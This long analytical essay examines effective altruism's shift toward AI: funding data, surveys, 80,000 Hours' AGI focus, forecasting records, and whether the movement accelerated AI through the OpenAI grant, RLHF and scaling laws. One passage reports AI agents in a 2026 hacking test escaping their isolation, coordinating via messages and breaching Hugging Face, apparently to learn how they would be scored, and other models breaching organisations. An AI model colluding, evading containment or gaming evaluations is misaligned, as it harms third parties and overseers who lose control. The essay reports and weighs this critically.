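In his Astral Codex Ten reply, *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, Scott Alexander denied that everyone is already an effective altruist. He defined one as someone who gives away a fixed share of their income or works for a charity, thinks as hard about which causes matter as an investor does about stocks, and acts on the answer. He guessed that fewer than one person in ten meets the first condition, and that fewer than one in ten of those meets the second, which would leave less than 1% of people. He compared the movement to Alcoholics Anonymous, since many drinkers want to stop but some need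 meetings and friends to manage it. He doubted that he would give as much if he had never signed a pledge.

This is a good answer to the claim that the movement adds nothing to ordinary charity. It also helps explain why someone might want to keep the philosophy and the meetings as well as the malaria nets. But the comparison works for any cause that needs committed donors, so it doesn't show that AI is a good cause.

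For that, Alexander relied on another argument. He wrote that when people try a serious analysis, they find that under many assumptions the calculations favour reducing existential risk, and that anyone who has never felt tempted by this conclusion "hasn't tried the serious analysis". He added that other assumptions and methods avoid it. The conclusion is tempting, but it can depend on whether a donor counts people who have not been born.

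Alexander also said that he had asked people who complained about the focus on AI whether they gave to malaria charities, and they almost never did. People who worried about AI told him they had spent ten hours on a spreadsheet, given up and donated to both causes. This may be true of the people he meets, and it makes the critics look inconsistent, but a person who gives nothing can still be right about where other people's money should go.

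DeBoer's complaint is also hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's. DeBoer wrote that anyone who visits the movement's own spaces finds that "it's all weirdos", and that its interest in AI was plain to see. If he was right, the movement was no longer hiding much by 2023. Most of Weiss-Blatt's quotations date from 2011 to 2020, so the two critics may have been describing different periods.

### Where the money went

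If the movement had used poverty only to attract recruits, it would probably have spent as little on it as possible. *Historical EA funding data*, one member's 2022 tally of public records, shows $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, of which about 63%, or roughly $1.6 billion, went to global health. Animal charities' projected share of the money in 2022 was about 5%.

That is far too much for an advertisement, so the charity was real. But the spending doesn't show what the leaders would have preferred, because much of the money came through GiveWell, whose donors chose it for its work on poverty. Some leaders may still have wished that more of the money had gone elsewhere.

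A reader who commented on the 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* calculated that between 2022 and 2024 grants fell by 9% for global health, 13% for the long-term future and existential risk, and 23% for animals. So there was no large shift of money from poverty to AI in those two years. The reader thought the 2025 figures were still too noisy to use, because organisations publish their grants at different times of the year.

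A more recent estimate does show a shift. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Lucas Moore of Giving What We Can estimated that global catastrophic risks received about 30% of the money, up from about 20% in 2024. Global health received about 50%, animals 10% and climate change 5%. The catastrophic risks category includes pandemics and other dangers, so AI's own share must be lower. Moore called the estimate a rough look, made with the help of an AI model, and the underlying sums are not public. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for about 80% of the total, so the division reflects the choices of a few people more than those of ordinary members.

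Some funders close to the movement do give most of their money to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives money, allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI (Garcia, 2025, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*). But the fund says openly that it exists to secure humanity's future, so applicants have no reason to expect it to pay for malaria nets.

MacAskill's recent description of the movement roughly matches these figures. Shortform's *EA, AI, and the End of Work* summarises his interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, which covered three main areas: health in poor countries, animal welfare, and preparation for existential risks such as pandemics and AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism described the movement similarly in 2015, calling it a big tent. Someone who hears MacAskill's description today learns about AI at the start. But a list of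 three causes doesn't show which one the speaker would put first, and some recruits later felt misled about that.

### What members say they want

Weiss-Blatt's charge is about what happens to recruits as well as money. In a 2019 survey from Rethink Priorities, 42% of members said they had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks. So almost a quarter of all respondents had left poverty for another cause, and a similar proportion had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks, although the two groups are not necessarily the same people.

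That is the movement through the funnel that Gleiberman described, but it is also what anyone would expect if the arguments for existential risk were persuasive. More than half of the members had not changed their cause.

Moss and Schmiess found in another of the movement's surveys that more committed members also care more about the long-term future. These members may have heard more of the arguments, or felt more pressure to agree. People who preferred poverty as a cause may also have lost interest and left, and Gleiberman noticed that many who objected to the emphasis on AI seemed to have drifted away since 2018. A survey of members leaves out people who felt deceived and quit, so it will make recruitment look more honest than it was.

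The cause a movement advertises affects who joins. *EA Survey*, which covers answers from 2022 and 2023, reports that 31.5% of respondents thought they probably would not have become involved if the movement had supported different causes. Learning the leaders' real priorities at the start could have changed a major decision for those people. They don't necessarily regret joining, since some may be glad that the first cause they heard about led them to a second.

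Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* notes that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys of the movement. By 2024, support for work on AI had been rising for years, but so had support for animal welfare, which was among the highest-rated causes for the first time. The rise of animal welfare would be hard to explain if the whole movement existed to turn poverty donors into AI donors. At least half of those surveyed thought that each of the main causes deserved significant resources.

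### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) said it was plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had kept publishing advice on many other problems.

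In the version on its own website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours said it would keep its old articles online but do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI. It would still list jobs outside AI, but with a higher bar for including them, and would do less to build the wider movement. It admitted that other causes would become more neglected as a result, and suggested that people start new organisations to advise on careers in fields such as nuclear security.

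80,000 Hours denied that its values had changed, saying that it still wanted to do the most good and had concluded that AI was now the best way to do it. One critic on the EA Forum wrote that comparing causes had been the organisation's whole purpose, and that it was now "effectively saying the analysis is done". Koehler replied for 80,000 Hours that people and organisations always have to choose an intermediate goal in order to do good. Most charities do, as GiveWell did when it chose poverty long ago. But people went to 80,000 Hours for help in choosing a goal, so they lost more when it settled on one.

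The announcement supports Weiss-Blatt's view of where the movement's leading organisations were heading. It also removes much of the reason for her complaint, because a student who asks 80,000 Hours for advice today can find out beforehand what it thinks, and it lets outsiders check the reasoning. The organisation has since replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade". It says it now thinks the new systems are more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. If they arrive later, other causes will have gone without its help for longer.

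One of 80,000 Hours' decisions still resembles the old way of recruiting. It went ahead with a commercial edition of its general career guide, partly because it already had a book deal and a nearly finished text. It also expected the book to reach more people and to encourage a way of thinking about careers that would help with its "new, more narrow goals". It explained this plan on its website, but people who pick up the guide in a bookshop will know about the plan only if the book explains it too.

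## Dylan Matthews's retraction, 2026

On 15 April 2026, Dylan Matthews posted *The AI people have been right a lot* on the EA Forum. Matthews, who had accused computer scientists of choosing their own cause, had since left journalism and was working for Coefficient Giving. He found it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had misjudged AI in 2015, when he feared that a speculative worry was distracting the movement from poor people and farm animals.

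### What Matthews took back

Matthews described what became of three people he met at the Google conference. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell shapes the personality of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which does technical safety work outside the big companies. Matthews had thought a career in AI was "a pretty bad bet", but for these three it turned out far better than he had imagined.

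Matthews admits that he doesn't remember everyone he talked to, and people tend to remember strangers who later become well known. Askell and Shlegeris were not yet working on AI safety full time. Their careers show that the field became important, but they are weak evidence that the people at the conference were unusually good at choosing causes.

Matthews blames two habits of thought. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks mainstream institutions are worse at prediction than he had supposed, or have less reason to try. Holden Karnofsky made much the same mistake in 2012, when he took computer scientists' silence about MIRI as a sign that they had good counterarguments. But Matthews slightly exaggerates how silent computer scientists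 were about AI risk. By August 2015 many machine-learning researchers had signed an open letter asking for more safety research, though it was milder than the warnings he had in mind.

His other mistake was a distaste for anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outwit people seemed too speculative to him. In 2015 nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the case for worrying relied on abstract reasoning. Matthews still distrusts such reasoning in general, and cites the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where it went badly wrong.

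Matthews does not endorse any particular estimate of the danger. The people he praises disagree about it, and he says his error was to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously, not to reject their exact views. He still thinks 30% annual economic growth is unlikely, and he doesn't expect AI to be running robot factories in the desert soon. He does not revisit his earlier arguments about the 10^52 future people or about computer science majors having convinced each other.

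Matthews mentions in passing that he works for Coefficient Giving, which has funded AI safety since 2015. The job gives him a reason to think well of the field. That hardly affects his point about AI's progress, which anyone can check. It is a bigger concern when he says that he now trusts "this specific community of people" much more, because his employer funds some of that community's work. He may have taken the job because he had already changed his mind, but he doesn't say in the essay.

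People could use the retraction to argue that the movement foresaw AI's progress, that it was right about the danger, or that its work has helped. These are separate claims. The movement could have foreseen the progress but been wrong about the danger, and its work might not have helped in either case.

### The forecasting record

AI has improved quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its estimates, which come mostly from software tasks, rose roughly two-hundredfold, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

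Matthews credits two people from the movement's circles, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, with very accurate predictions for 2025. Both took part in a survey that asked 421 people to forecast the year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that Cotra came third and Wildeford fourteenth. The median forecast is a better test of the whole group. Most of the group were fairly new to AI and worried about it, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

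| What they forecast | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
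| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts, although the one for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. A new OpenAI model, o3, raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so anyone who answered late had less to predict. The forecasts about money and public opinion were much less accurate. Even people who expected AI to advance quickly predicted only about half of what the companies earned, and they overestimated public concern more than threefold.

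The survey had no comparison group of economists or sceptics, so it can't show that its participants forecast better than outsiders. Epoch AI also found that participants who expected machines to surpass all human workers by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. Accurately predicting next year's test scores is therefore little evidence that someone is right about the next decade.

Matthews also praised Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted AGI by 2027. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews put the likely total at $650–700 billion. Matthews wrote that most of the essay's predictions had turned out right, citing a retrospective that appears to be Harris's *How did Leopold do* (2026).

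Harris had Claude, an AI company's product, grade forecasts that favour AI companies, though readers could check its sources. The review found investment ahead of schedule and revenue behind, at $60 billion in March against a predicted $100 billion by the middle of the year. A commenter complained that it had neglected the essay's central prediction, an arms race with China, which the commenter saw no sign of. Harris then added a section on it. A later scorecard, also called *Situational Awareness* (2026) and partly written by AI, counted three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four still open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade. "Most" is therefore accurate only for the predictions that anyone can grade yet.

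Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in his forecasts. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, reported that he had turned the essay into an investment thesis for a fund of more than $1.5 billion. He gains if other investors agree with him, but he also stands to lose if he is wrong.

Other forecasts from these circles were too bold. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Faulty test problems may explain some of the shortfall. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 of the test's 500 problems, mostly ones that models kept failing, and found at least 59.4% of them faulty, or about 16% of the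 whole test.

The movement's older forecasts mostly put advanced AI too late. Cotra's 2020 study for Open Philanthropy put transformative AI around the 2050s. As late as 2022, William MacAskill wrote that AGI might be more than fifty years away, though it could also come within twenty. One critic remembers arguing with members around 2016 that MIRI was neglecting machine learning, the approach that later succeeded. Members were right to expect AI to matter, as Matthews now concedes, but many did not foresee when or how.

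### Evidence about the danger

In July 2026, three months after the retraction, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests since April, Anadolu Agency reported.

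This resembles part of what GiveWell described in 2015, a machine that pursues the goal it was given by means its makers did not intend. It is also good evidence that leading companies can lose control of their systems without noticing for days. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so somebody had already set them to attack something, and people contained them afterwards. Human extinction is a very large step from there, and these incidents provide little evidence about it.

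Supporters can also remember the original warnings selectively. Someone who took part in online discussions of AI safety in 2019 complained that people now forget what they thought the problem was at the time, which makes the field's record look better. A fair test would compare the break-ins with what particular people wrote beforehand.

Experts still disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) set a high bar for AGI, defining it as AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The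 institute has warned that the median expert seems to be underestimating progress substantially.

By contrast, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to automate coding fully, one in 2029 and the other in the early 2030s. That is an easier milestone than AGI, but the gap between the forecasts is still wide. None of these dates measures danger, since someone who expects AGI in 2050 may fear it more than someone who expects it in 2030. But the dates affect how urgent the work is and how much of today's research will still apply when AGI arrives.

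### A dissent about a bubble

Some members think the movement has already been too impressed by AI. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (Bouchard, 2025) argued on 5 December that investors had very probably inflated a bubble and that the movement shared their optimism. Bouchard wrote the post as a time capsule for members to open after the crash, and hoped they would then examine their beliefs more deeply than they had after FTX.

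Bouchard feared they would instead explain the failure away or keep postponing the date, as Elon Musk has done with self-driving cars. In the post, Bouchard called *Situational Awareness*, which Matthews would praise four months later, an "extremely dubious essay" with made-up graphs. Bouchard also cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and quoted Toby Ord on reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts. Ord calculated that to gain as much from this method as from one past generation of GPT models, the makers of Grok 4 would have to replace every chip in their data centre with five whole data centres and use five years of the world's electricity.

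A commenter called Mjreard agreed that members overestimated how close AGI was, but replied that "unlikely" could still mean a 10% chance, which would be enough to justify the movement's work. This is the ordinary expected-value argument, and 10% is large enough to avoid Pascal's mugging. Another commenter, Arepo, thought the conclusion could be dangerously wrong, because the same money might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and some AI policies might increase the danger. Arepo is right that 10% doesn't settle the matter, because a donor also has to know how much the work lowers the risk and what else the money could do.

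Bouchard also wrote that generative AI had little practical or financial value for business customers. The 2025 revenue figures count against this, but revenue isn't profit, and Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, had put OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses at more than $5 billion a year each. Progress did not stall either, as the model with the twelve-hour score came out two months after Bouchard's post. Bouchard doubts that such tests measure anything useful, but the Hugging Face break-in affected a real company.

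No crash had come by September 2026, when Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Prices also rise in a bubble, so this doesn't refute Bouchard, but a crash wouldn't prove Bouchard right about AGI either. An answer in the Forum thread *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* distinguishes between money as something developers need to build AGI and money as a sign that AGI is near. A crash could slow the work by cutting off funds even if the technology was sound. British railways kept running after many people who had bought shares in them in the 1840s lost their savings.

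Remmelt had a different reason for wanting the movement to prepare for a crash. He thought a crash would weaken the AI companies and turn journalists against them, which would give campaigners a chance to restrain the companies.

### Has the safety work changed anything?

When Matthews's essay appeared on the Forum, one reader conceded that AI had advanced far faster than they had thought possible, but asked what the safety movement had changed. The reader argued that films such as *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before. MIRI had existed for 25 years and Redwood for five, but the reader, who admitted knowing little about the field, couldn't name a breakthrough by either. They also thought AI companies would have studied their models anyway, because customers don't want a product nobody understands. They suggested that effective altruism might have done more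 good if it had kept to malaria nets and hen welfare.

One reply pointed to an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a petri dish, which is easy and proves little about patients. The experiment is also weak support for interpretability in particular, because one team, barred from using the main interpretability technique, searched the training data instead.

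Another reply compared the companies' interpretability research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind seemed to produce more influential work than OpenAI, and far more than the rest. If commercial pressure alone drove this research, companies in the same market should do similar amounts of it. The comparison relied on a rough count of citations, and differences in size or research culture, rather than concern about safety, could explain the gap. But it was one of the few attempts in the thread to test what would have happened without the movement.

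A member who had once opposed 80,000 Hours' turn towards AI gave a longer list, which included better-staffed government safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, training programmes for researchers and campaigns for new policies. Much of this depended on people who took lower-paid or less glamorous jobs than they could have had. A third participant objected that the list did not answer the question, since institutes and training are only means to safety and some of them might have appeared anyway. The member replied that AI had not yet been able to cause a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

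That reply is reasonable, but it means the list can't show that anyone is safer. The break-in three months later was a partial test. METR and Redwood, two of the organisations named in the thread, each published a report on it in August, alongside OpenAI's. Without those reports, the public would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's account of its own failure. But the evaluators did not prevent the attack, and had they not existed, governments or security firms might have investigated it instead. The evidence supports the modest claim that the movement helped build organisations able to investigate AI companies, but it doesn't show that catastrophe has become less likely.

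A participant in the thread thought a stronger criticism was that early safety efforts had helped start the race to build advanced AI. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj likewise suggests that the prediction itself may have done harm.

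## The charge that the movement sped up the AI it feared

In a 2015 Vox article, Dylan Matthews worried that some attendees of a conference would endanger the world while trying to save it. He found it hard to think of any remedy for the danger from AI except more AI research, which "might increase the likelihood of the very apocalypse this camp frets over".

This was a guess about the future, much like the one Holden Karnofsky had made about MIRI in 2012. Eleven years after Matthews's article, critics could name specific discoveries, grants and companies. Some of the harshest critics shared the movement's fear of AI. One commenter wrote on the EA Forum that speeding up AI had done far more harm than the FTX fraud, and might have made effective altruism harmful overall.

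### Advancing safety faster than capability

Ryan Carey replied in 2015 that Matthews had overlooked much of the movement's work on AI risk. Besides doing research, he said, members were rallying researchers, briefing politicians, forecasting the technology and planning for it. Carey wrote that distrusting one research plan was no reason to give up on the rest. This is a fair answer to the claim that research was the only remedy. But even warning people that AI will be immensely powerful can speed up its development, if the warning persuades someone to build it.

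For technical research, Carey relied on the idea of differential progress, whose supporters try to advance safety faster than AI capabilities. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and reliable ways to control it are 25 years away, leaving people exposed to the danger for five years. A discovery that brings control forward by six years and dangerous AI by two would cut the exposure to one year. One that brings both forward by three years would leave it at five, and one that brings dangerous AI forward by four years and control by only two would increase it to seven.

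So safety research can speed up AI and still be worth doing. But nobody knows the dates, and one discovery often both makes AI safer and speeds it up. Customers want an assistant that follows their instructions, so a method that makes a model do as people ask also helps companies sell it.

Carey's example shows how hard the two are to separate. He cited a talk in which Stuart Russell recommended more work on machines that infer what people want from their behaviour, and less on fine-tuning deep neural networks, the kind of system behind most recent progress. Two years later, researchers at OpenAI were developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns what people want from their judgements and uses the result to train a deep neural network. RLHF partly resembles both the work Russell wanted more of and the work he wanted less of.

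### Hao's history and Henry's essay

The journalist Karen Hao gives much of the later history in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025). She writes that many of the things that made OpenAI famous "had begun as AI safety projects", including scaling laws, code generation and RLHF. Many people who feared AI came to believe that Sam Altman had taken their work and turned it against their values. Hao thinks that they and the enthusiasts for rapid progress were "preaching from the same bible", since both treated advanced AI as nearly inevitable and wanted people like themselves to control it.

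In the summer of 2026, henryaj, who had come to effective altruism in about 2013 and taken the 10% pledge in 2016, used this history to make a charge against the movement. The essay *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* responds to Matthews's retraction and compares people who worried about AI with virologists who rightly saw that viruses were dangerous, made some more dangerous to study them, and "plausibly caused" the Covid-19 pandemic. Scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began that way, so the comparison does more to explain the charge than to support it. henryaj also admits that all of this might have happened without the movement.

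In the essay, published the week Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems, henryaj wrongly assumed that the attacker had used a freely available model or tricked a commercial one into helping. OpenAI soon found that its own agents were probably responsible. The essay was right that Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, because the leading commercial models refused to process the malicious code. The correction slightly strengthens the essay's main argument, since the agents belonged to a company that Open Philanthropy had once supported, but it doesn't show whether that support made any difference.

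### Introductions and early money

The charge is hardest to check where it concerns the earliest events. In the Forum discussion of Matthews's retraction, one participant suggested that early safety advocates had introduced the co-founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, helped start OpenAI, and made several of the industry's future leaders obsessed with advanced AI. The participant admitted not having looked into the history.

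Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a well-documented example of someone who feared AI and then helped to build it. But he had given money for safety research before he spoke at the movement's 2015 conference, so nobody there had to persuade him that AI mattered. Without the movement, he would probably still have been wealthy and worried about AI, and he might have founded a company anyway.

Dustin Moskovitz was much closer to the movement. Long before ChatGPT, he sat on the board of Vicarious, which did pure AI research for most of its existence, and he later became an early investor in Anthropic. Vicarious eventually turned to robotics and is not among today's leading AI companies, so his role there probably did little to start the race.

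### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, made its most criticised AI grant in March 2017. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains the decision to recommend $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in three yearly payments of $10 million. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked, and most of its work at the time was on making AI more capable. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance.

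Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money. Its staff reasoned that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, a leading laboratory would have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. They thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

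The movement was closely involved in the decision. Open Philanthropy said that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger grant in response. A grant restricted to safety would have been harder to criticise, although it might have freed OpenAI to spend its other money on making AI more capable.

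Criticism began almost at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the company must have wanted something else from the deal, most obviously a respected funder's endorsement of it as a safety project. Such an endorsement could have helped OpenAI recruit people who would otherwise have refused to work on advanced AI. Hoffman's argument is plausible, but it rests on inference, and nobody has counted such recruits.

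Years later, someone on the EA Forum asked what the board seat had achieved. Moskovitz replied that the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant was "effectively 0%", which is easy to accept because OpenAI had already existed for more than a year. He thought that without the $30 million, OpenAI would most likely have raised money from investors and set up its profit-making arm before 2019. Otherwise, its original backers might have given more. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI down.

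Another participant replied by modeling research as a lottery in which each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive AI system. If a laboratory has no other money, a $30 million grant gives it a 26% chance of at least one success. If it already has $100 million, the grant raises its chance from 63% to 73%. If it has $1 billion, it is almost certain to succeed without the grant. OpenAI's founders had offered up to $1 billion, so the grant's effect depends on how much of that OpenAI could have collected.

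Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. On the board of Vicarious, he had seen investors pay for an exciting story and smaller achievements without waiting for a breakthrough. He had funded the grant, so he had a reason to defend it, but he also knew how such companies raise money. The $30 million was about 0.2% of the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by 2023. Early money can matter more than its size suggests, but the effect would have to be enormous for Open Philanthropy to be one of the main causes of OpenAI's success.

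The benefits of the board seat are no easier to find. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but was unsure what else he could legally share. Another participant recalled Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, saying that the seat had led to good changes she was not free to describe. Karnofsky later gave up the seat because his wife had co-founded Anthropic, and he backed Helen Toner as his successor. She lost the seat after voting to dismiss Altman. One commenter thought that this loss had destroyed all the deal's value. On the public evidence, the grant looks more like an expensive disappointment than a cause of the race.

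### RLHF

To train a model with RLHF, a company has the model write several answers to the same question, and people choose the best ones. The company uses these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like. The first model then writes many more answers, the second scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies use this method to turn a program that continues a piece of text into an assistant that follows instructions.

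Christiano did much of the early work on the approach. Filan (2021) introduced him in an interview as a former head of OpenAI's language-model alignment team and a research associate at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. He first wrote about the approach in 2015 and from 2017 pursued it full time at OpenAI, where Amodei was his manager. He had considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei persuaded him that real people's judgements would be more convincing. Geoffrey Irving then led a larger team that applied the method to language models. henryaj is roughly right to credit Christiano and Amodei, who both had close ties to the movement.

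The essay also says RLHF was essential, because without it models only produce plausible-sounding text. Christiano disagreed in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought companies could have got most of the benefit by training models to imitate good answers. OpenAI had sold one model trained roughly that way and a later one trained with RLHF, and comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference. In his view, ChatGPT caused a sensation mainly because it was easy to use and few people had noticed how good the underlying models had become.

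He also thought the work was worth doing for the sake of safety. Researchers can't study how a model learns to mislead the people who grade it until someone has built a model that learns from grades. Several more ambitious safety methods need the same techniques. And if researchers avoided making AI useful, he argued, people would underestimate it for longer and then face a more sudden jump when they learned what it could do.

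Long after writing the post, Christiano added a footnote guessing that he was among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI from 2017 to 2020, but not in the top ten. He also guessed that he brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, and he called all of these wild guesses. A critic had already argued in the comments that the effect was much larger. The critic attributed about $10 billion of extra investment to ChatGPT, which had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and thought RLHF explained at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

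When the two compared figures for ChatGPT, they disagreed less than they had seemed to. The critic put total spending on AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano thought that such an increase might speed up advanced AI by one or two weeks, and that OpenAI could have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. The critic's estimate was 8–16 weeks. If half of that was due to RLHF, the method sped up advanced AI by one to two months. None of these effects was measured, but even the critic's highest estimate was under four months.

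In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that behaved so erratically that the critic called it "economically unviable". One well-informed observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, its behavior is some evidence that chatbots needed RLHF to become viable products. But Sydney also repeated itself a lot, which some earlier models without RLHF had not done, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

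Christiano's other defence was that somebody else would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. The critic replied that Anthropic was the only other laboratory working to make AI more capable that had built its own version, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano said that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done it, but the critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety. If another safety researcher would have done the same work in Christiano's place, the charge against the movement could still hold, because safety researchers as a group would have changed a great deal even if he personally had changed nothing.

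One reader argued that if the work on RLHF would have happened anyway, it was useless for safety as well as harmless. Someone replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect anyone has in science. That is right, but a defender who counts RLHF's early arrival as a gain for safety must also count any harm from speeding up AI.

### Scaling laws and ten thousand chips

Christiano thought critics had a better argument than the one about RLHF, namely that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models in the first place. This argument involves scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how far a model's errors will fall as its makers add computing power and data. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company spends $10,000, then $100,000, then $1 million on test models, and that an error score falls from 100 to 90 to 81. If every tenfold increase in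 spending continues to cut the score by a tenth, a $100 million model should score about 66. The company still doesn't know exactly what such a model will be able to do, but it can estimate the error score before spending the $100 million.

People who fear AI have a good reason to want such a formula, because it helps show how soon the danger might arrive, but investors want it for a different reason. henryaj writes that a "small cadre of EAs" worked out the scaling laws early, and that nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model without them. The claim about spending is a little too strong, since investors often take large risks without a formula, though they probably would have moved more slowly without this one. Other essential ideas came from elsewhere. Google researchers introduced the transformer, and Alec Radford of OpenAI applied it to learning from large amounts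 of text. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's post said that Radford's work had nothing to do with alignment.

The essay also quotes Hao's account of how OpenAI decided to scale up its language models. Microsoft was about to supply the company with a supercomputer containing ten thousand Nvidia V100 chips. OpenAI had already made a modestly larger version of GPT-2, and Amodei wanted to use all the chips for the next model, which became GPT-3. Many colleagues doubted this would work, and some thought a more gradual increase would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and other leaders backed him.

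This is the best evidence for the charge, because Amodei's colleagues were proposing a slower alternative at the time. Google had invented the transformer but had at first decided against expanding its language models aggressively, so it might not have built a model of that size right away if OpenAI hadn't. But Amodei could not have used the chips without the other leaders' support, and Microsoft was going to deliver them whatever he proposed. Without him, OpenAI would probably have built such a model later. The delay could have been a few months or a couple of years, and nobody has a good way to tell.

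The success of GPT-3, a model Amodei had pushed for, also helped the movement grow. Hao reports that the leap from GPT-2 made the danger of AI seem more urgent, and that funding for AI safety research connected to the movement rose above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, from an average of less than half that over the previous seven years. Online forums encouraged newcomers to take jobs at the leading laboratories, where they could act as watchdogs, and some of the people GPT-3 had alarmed went to work there. They knew this could speed up AI development, and called the danger "acceleration risk".

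### The case for Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and announced Anthropic in 2021. According to Hao, they took the possibility of an AI catastrophe more seriously than Altman did and no longer trusted him. The movement's ties to the new company included Moskovitz's investment, Karnofsky's marriage and many of Anthropic's early employees. Those ties have since made some people very rich, which critics raise as a separate complaint.

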